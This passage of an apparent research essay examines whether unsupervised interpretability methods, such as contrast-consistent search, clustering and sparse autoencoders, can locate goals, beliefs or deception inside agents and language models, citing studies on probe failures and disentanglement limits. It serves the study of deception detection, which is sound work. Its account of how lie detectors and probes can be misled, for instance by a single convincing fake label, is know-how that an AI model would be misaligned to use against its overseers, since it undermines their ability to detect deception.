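If the agent has no internal variable for the intention, goal or deception being studied, supervised and unsupervised methods both fail, but a supervised probe's poor score on new examples is a warning. Unsupervised methods provide no such warning, because k-means returns the requested number of clusters and a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features whatever the activations contain.

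### Behaviour without a matching feature

An agent's behaviour can follow a pattern without anything inside the agent corresponding to it. An opponent might notice that a chess program often plays discovered attacks and use this to analyse its play, but Smith and colleagues point out that the program may have no feature for discovered attacks.

A very simple chess program might judge positions only by counting material, with 9 points for a queen. In one game, its rook stands behind its own bishop on a file, with the enemy queen at the other end. The program tries every legal move and finds that if the bishop moves away with check, the opponent has to answer the check and the rook can then take the queen. In the next game, a knight's move opens a bishop's line of attack, and the program finds it by the same trial and error. The expected gain in material rises both times, but it also rises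 for a fork or a pin, so clustering the program's internal numbers might reveal "about to win material" but not "discovered attack". Labels would at least expose this gap. Code can label discovered attacks from the board, and a probe trained on those labels would do little better on the program's internal numbers than on the board itself.

Smith and colleagues also imagine a table that stores a response to every question. Some responses might count as lies, but nobody could use the known lies to find the rest, because where they are stored follows no pattern. Such a table is impossible for open conversation, but chess programs use similar tables for endgames with up to seven pieces.

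Smith and colleagues don't find the chess mechanism very plausible for language models, and they offer it only to show that such computation exists. It is a more practical concern for game agents, since AlphaZero and the Stratego program Ataraxos both search during play. Deception would be easiest to detect in an agent with a single feature that is active whenever it deceives, but by default Smith and colleagues expect simple kinds of deception to rely on separate mechanisms.

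### The case for shared concepts

Others expect capable systems to converge on the same concepts. The best-known version of this view, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is based on what helps a system predict. For example, a scratch on a cube appears in hundreds of camera frames. A predictor can save effort by storing the scratch once, along with the cube's position and orientation, instead of working out each patch of each frame separately. Information that matters in many places is useful to any predictor, and the concepts people have words for often summarize such information.

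AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence, because it learned only from its own games and probes still found material and other human concepts in it. World models provide more evidence. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained three designs on three simple control tasks. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct images and predict rewards, TD-MPC2 learns to predict rewards without reconstructing images, and LeWorldModel learns only to predict its own next representation. Despite these differences, small neural networks used as probes read positions from the models with errors of 0 to 7% in most conditions, where 100% is the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Velocity errors were larger, at 3 to 22%.

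Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cite a theoretical argument by Richens and colleagues (2025) that any sufficiently general goal-directed agent must implicitly learn a world model. But an implicit model may not exist as a separate variable that a method could isolate.

The same experiments show how far an agent's success can come apart from its world model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model faithful if it gives different states different representations and satisfies

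f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

Here s is the true state, a is the action, f is the environment's real dynamics, r turns a state into the model's representation, and f̂ is the model's prediction step. Predicting inside the model must give the same result as letting the environment move on and then encoding what happened. Latent rollout consistency measures this as the R² between the predicted representation after a number of steps and the representation of what the agent observed.

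In one task, a cart has to move so that a hanging pole swings upright. The table shows two models that received one camera frame at a time, plus the true velocities.

| Model | Consistency after 30 steps | Reward | Reward when given the full state |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 5.0% | 865 | 878 |
| LeWorldModel | 94.4% | 195 | 757 |

TD-MPC2 earned nearly full reward with a world model whose predictions were nearly useless after 30 steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training on reward allows shortcuts, or that the parts of the network that choose actions and estimate value hold the missing information. If so, the world model would be the wrong place to look for the agent's expectations. LeWorldModel, by contrast, predicted well but planned badly, because swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples, not as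 a rule about all world models.

The evidence that different systems learn the same concepts is strongest for concepts like position, which a simulator can label anyway. None of it concerns goals or bluffs, and AlphaZero also has concepts that seem unfamiliar to human players. Even if two systems share a concept, they may not store it separately from other concepts. The mathematics first proposed for natural abstractions gives a single summary that mixes, for example, a cube, a table and the lighting in a scene, and leaves open how to divide that summary into parts.

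### Why unlabelled data can't separate two factors

Suppose two independent quantities vary inside the delivery robot that detours past its charging station. The first, z₁, is how strongly the charger attracts it, and the second, z₂, is how strongly wide corridors do. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The robot's activations depend on both, and an unsupervised method has to recover them from the activations alone. Now rotate the two quantities by 45 degrees:

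u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Since they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so they have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. If a function g turns z into activations, then undoing the rotation and applying g turns u into the same activations. Both descriptions therefore give every recording the same probability. A method that returns u₁ has found a mixture of charger and corridors, and more recordings of the robot would not reveal the mistake.

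Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem is general. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density have infinitely many alternative descriptions in which every new coordinate depends on every original factor, while the distribution stays the same. This holds even if the factors are not normally distributed, because one can stretch each factor until it is normal, rotate, and then reverse the stretching.

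Unsupervised learning can still work despite the theorem, but a method has to rely on assumptions about the data. For example, a classical result shows that independent factors can be separated if they combine linearly and are not normally distributed. Sparse autoencoders rely on the related assumptions that features add up and that only a few are active at once. In the chess example, check and a lost queen are each either present or absent, and each adds a fixed amount to the activations, so the four combinations form a rectangle whose sides point in the directions of the two features. But nobody knows in advance whether an agent represents its goal in a way that fits such assumptions.

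Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets to test the assumptions of existing methods. They compared six methods, each with six settings and 50 random starting points, and used the known factors to score how well each model separated them. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point.

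Good models existed, but finding them required labels, because scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify them. The setting that scored best on one dataset did at least as well on another as a random choice in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% when the measure of separation also changed. These models were autoencoders for images, so the figures may not apply to sparse autoencoders on robot policies. The features of those sparse autoencoders were fairly stable between runs, but runs can also agree because they share a wrong assumption.

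### Pairs that differ in a few factors

Pairs of recordings known to differ in just one factor can rule out the rotation. Suppose z₁ changes from 1 to 3 between two recordings while z₂ stays at 2. Only one coordinate changes in the original description, but both change in the rotated one, where u₁ goes from −0.71 to 0.71 and u₂ from 2.12 to 3.54. If a researcher knows that only one factor differs between the recordings, the rotated description must be wrong.

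*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem about a learner that sees pairs of images sharing some factors, and knows how many factors differ but not which. With unlimited data, every model that fits the pairs and the theorem's assumptions recovers the true factors, but not their order or scales. The factors must be independent and continuous, and each image must determine all of them. Which factors are shared must also vary from pair to pair in a way that distinguishes each factor from the others. In chess, for example, if check and the loss of a queen always changed together, no number of pairs would separate them.

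In practice, the number of changed factors is often unknown too. Locatello and colleagues estimated it for each pair by measuring how much each coordinate of the representation changed. They treated a coordinate as shared if its change was below the midpoint between the smallest and largest changes. They trained over 15,000 models on five datasets, including photographs of a real robot arm, and report that this method reliably separated the factors.

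Neighbouring video frames can provide such pairs, since usually only some of an arm's joints move between them. A simulator can provide better ones by copying a state, changing one thing and producing a new image. The simulator also records what changed, and that record is a kind of label.

A small change in the world can change several of an agent's internal states at once. Moving the coin in CoinRun may alter where the agent takes the coin to be, which obstacles matter and how much reward it expects. A pair of levels that differ only in the coin's position may therefore not isolate any one of these variables. An experimenter also can't copy an agent and change only its goal without already knowing where the goal is represented inside it.

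Beliefs are easier, because researchers can use a simulator to control what the agent sees. In the drawer example, they can move the cube without the robot seeing it. But the theorem assumes that the factors are independent, so they would have to do this often enough that the cube's location and the robot's belief vary independently.

### What a world model's predictions can identify

World models have more to learn from than single images, because they also observe actions and their effects. Researchers have begun to study when this is enough to recover the hidden state. But a faithful model need not keep the parts of the state separate. Take a faithful model, scramble its representation with any invertible function φ, and adjust its predictions to match:

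f̂′(z, a) = φ( f̂(φ⁻¹(z), a) )

For the representation φ(r(s)) of a state s, the new model predicts

f̂′(φ(r(s)), a) = φ( f̂(r(s), a) ) = φ( r(f(s, a)) )

The new model outputs the scrambled representation of the true next state, so it is as accurate as the old one. The scrambling function φ could be a rotation that mixes position with velocity. Perfect prediction therefore shows that a model has kept the state, but not that an unsupervised method could divide the state into the parts people care about.

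Current models also struggle to learn the state at all when their input encodes it in a complicated way. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the camera images in the cart task with the true state, scrambled by up to three invertible layers. The scrambling lost no information, but LeWorldModel solved the task only with one layer or none. With two layers, the probe's error for position was still only a little above 1.5%, compared with about 0.5% for one layer. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suspect that the models don't meet the theory's assumptions, or that their implementations depart from the theory.

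### Finding truth through negation

Even if a method isolates a variable, someone still has to recognise it. Contrast-consistent search is an attempt to do this using logic. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They expected few features of a language model other than truth to be consistent in this way.

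They turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). One obvious difference between the activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability p that the text is true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

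[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. This is also true when every text gets 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. The answer to the question is "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5. For the first pair, this average is 0.85.

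Across five language models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The answer to which the model gave a higher probability, after correcting for a general bias towards one answer, was right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead a model called UnifiedQA by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while contrast-consistent search stayed accurate, at 83.8%. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual format may have lowered its accuracy more than the false answers did. This weakens the result as evidence of hidden knowledge.

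The loss also doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood. Replacing every probability p with 1 − p changes which answers count as "yes" but leaves the first term the same, and barely changes the second when the probe is confident. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever version gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They suggest that conjunctions could show which version is correct, presumably because "A and B" is true less often than either statement alone.

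### Other features that pass the test

The larger problem is that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove this in a few lines. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property could be "has more than ten words". Now let the probe return p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The loss becomes

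[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

This probe has a perfect loss but has learned only to count words. A second proof shows that any probe can be changed to match any property without changing its loss, provided the loss formula treats high and low probabilities alike. Wherever the probe's answer disagrees with the property, the proof replaces each of the probe's two probabilities, p, with 1 − p.

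The proofs show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may find others instead. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds, using the language model Chinchilla and film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each text, the accuracy of unsupervised probes at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Clustering and principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, instead detected which word had been added. So did many runs of contrast-consistent search, some of which identified the word with 100% accuracy.

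In a more realistic test, each text included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. Another test only described Alice as someone who always answers questions about companies wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. In almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search, the probe then predicted her wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. The runs differed only in their random starting values. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the correct answers.

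Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent. Principal component analysis uses negation only through the contrast pairs, yet it gave much the same answers as contrast-consistent search, so the results seem to come mostly from the pairs. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that, in the film reviews, a probe might track only whether Alice's word matches the answer at the end of the text.

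They also predict that better consistency conditions won't solve the problem. A capable language model can represent what many people believe, and each person's beliefs are roughly consistent. The same ambiguity arises if the robot in the drawer example represents its partner's belief as well as its own.

### Looking for negation on a board

Burns and colleagues suggest that a method like theirs might detect lies by agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray each other. They did not test it on lying models, and it only works if the agent works out whether a statement is true. Diplomacy players exchange messages, but most game agents do not, so the method would need a substitute for negation, which it uses to pair each statement with its opposite.

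In chess, the obvious way to make contrast pairs is to swap colours. Turning the board round and exchanging the colours of all the pieces and the side to move converts a position x into a position x′. If White is winning in x, Black is winning in x′. A probe for "White is winning" should therefore satisfy p(x) = 1 − p(x′), and the loss from contrast-consistent search needs no other change. But "White has more pawns" and "White's king is safer" also satisfy this constraint whenever the two sides differ in those respects. In level positions, even "White is winning" violates it, because the statement is false in both x and x′.

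Some networks always receive the board from the perspective of the player to move. If nothing else in the input shows the colours, x and x′ are identical inputs and p(x) = p(x′) = p. The loss is then (2p − 1)² + p², which is smallest at p = 0.4, where it is still 0.2. The probe's average answer is exactly 0.5 for every position, so it can't classify anything.

A deception label stays the same, rather than reversing, when the players change places. If two poker players swap seats and cards, a bluff by one becomes a bluff by the other. A probe for "the player who bets is bluffing" would therefore have to satisfy p(x) = p(x′), where x′ is the position after the swap, but probes for "the player who bets has a weak hand" and "the pot is large" satisfy this condition too, and a probe that always returns 1 satisfies it perfectly.

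Colours don't help with most beliefs either, but mirroring can. If someone mirrors the room with the two drawers, a robot that believed the cube was on the left should now believe it is on the right. This works like negation, but the cube's true location, the drawer where it started and the partner's belief also switch sides, so mirroring can't distinguish them from the robot's belief.

Adding more logical relations would make the method depend even more on language. Conjunctions require joining two claims into a third, and nobody can join two chess positions with "and". An experimenter can make a bluff pointless without using words, by revealing the player's cards, but an experimenter who knows what this change should do to deception is supplying a label.

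### A few labels and a controlled change

Unsupervised methods could still greatly reduce the number of labels needed. The dictionary for OpenVLA has 16,384 features. If one feature matches the concept exactly and every other feature agrees with each label only by chance, half the time, then after 24 labelled examples the expected number of wrong features that still match every label is 16,384 / 2²⁴, or about 0.001. By contrast, a linear probe trained from scratch on 24 examples from a layer of 256 numbers could almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they were random, because it can use any direction instead of having to choose from a fixed list.

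This advantage exists only if the list contains the right feature. Locatello and colleagues (2018) compared accuracy after 100 and 10,000 labelled examples and found that models that scored higher on separating the factors didn't reliably need fewer labels. They caution that few of their models separated the factors well.

A wrong feature can also match the labels because it tracks something that occurs alongside what was labelled. If the charger always stands in a wide corridor, the feature for the charger and the feature for wide corridors will both match every label. A handful of examples with the charger in a narrow corridor separates them. Researchers can then amplify the remaining feature and see whether the robot turns towards the charger. They have to check the direction of the effect, because amplifying some features named for a movement made a robot arm move the opposite way.

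Unsupervised methods save little work for facts about the world, since a simulator can label these with almost no effort. They could save much more for goals, where each label may require building a new environment and observing the agent in it. They don't help with an agent like the simple chess program, whose habits have no matching feature. For tactical deception, researchers don't have even 24 labels they could trust to start with.

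A small set of labels also leaves little room for error. If researchers require a feature to match all 24 labels, one wrong label rules out the right feature. In the vault example, a single convincing fake labelled "safe" would have this effect.
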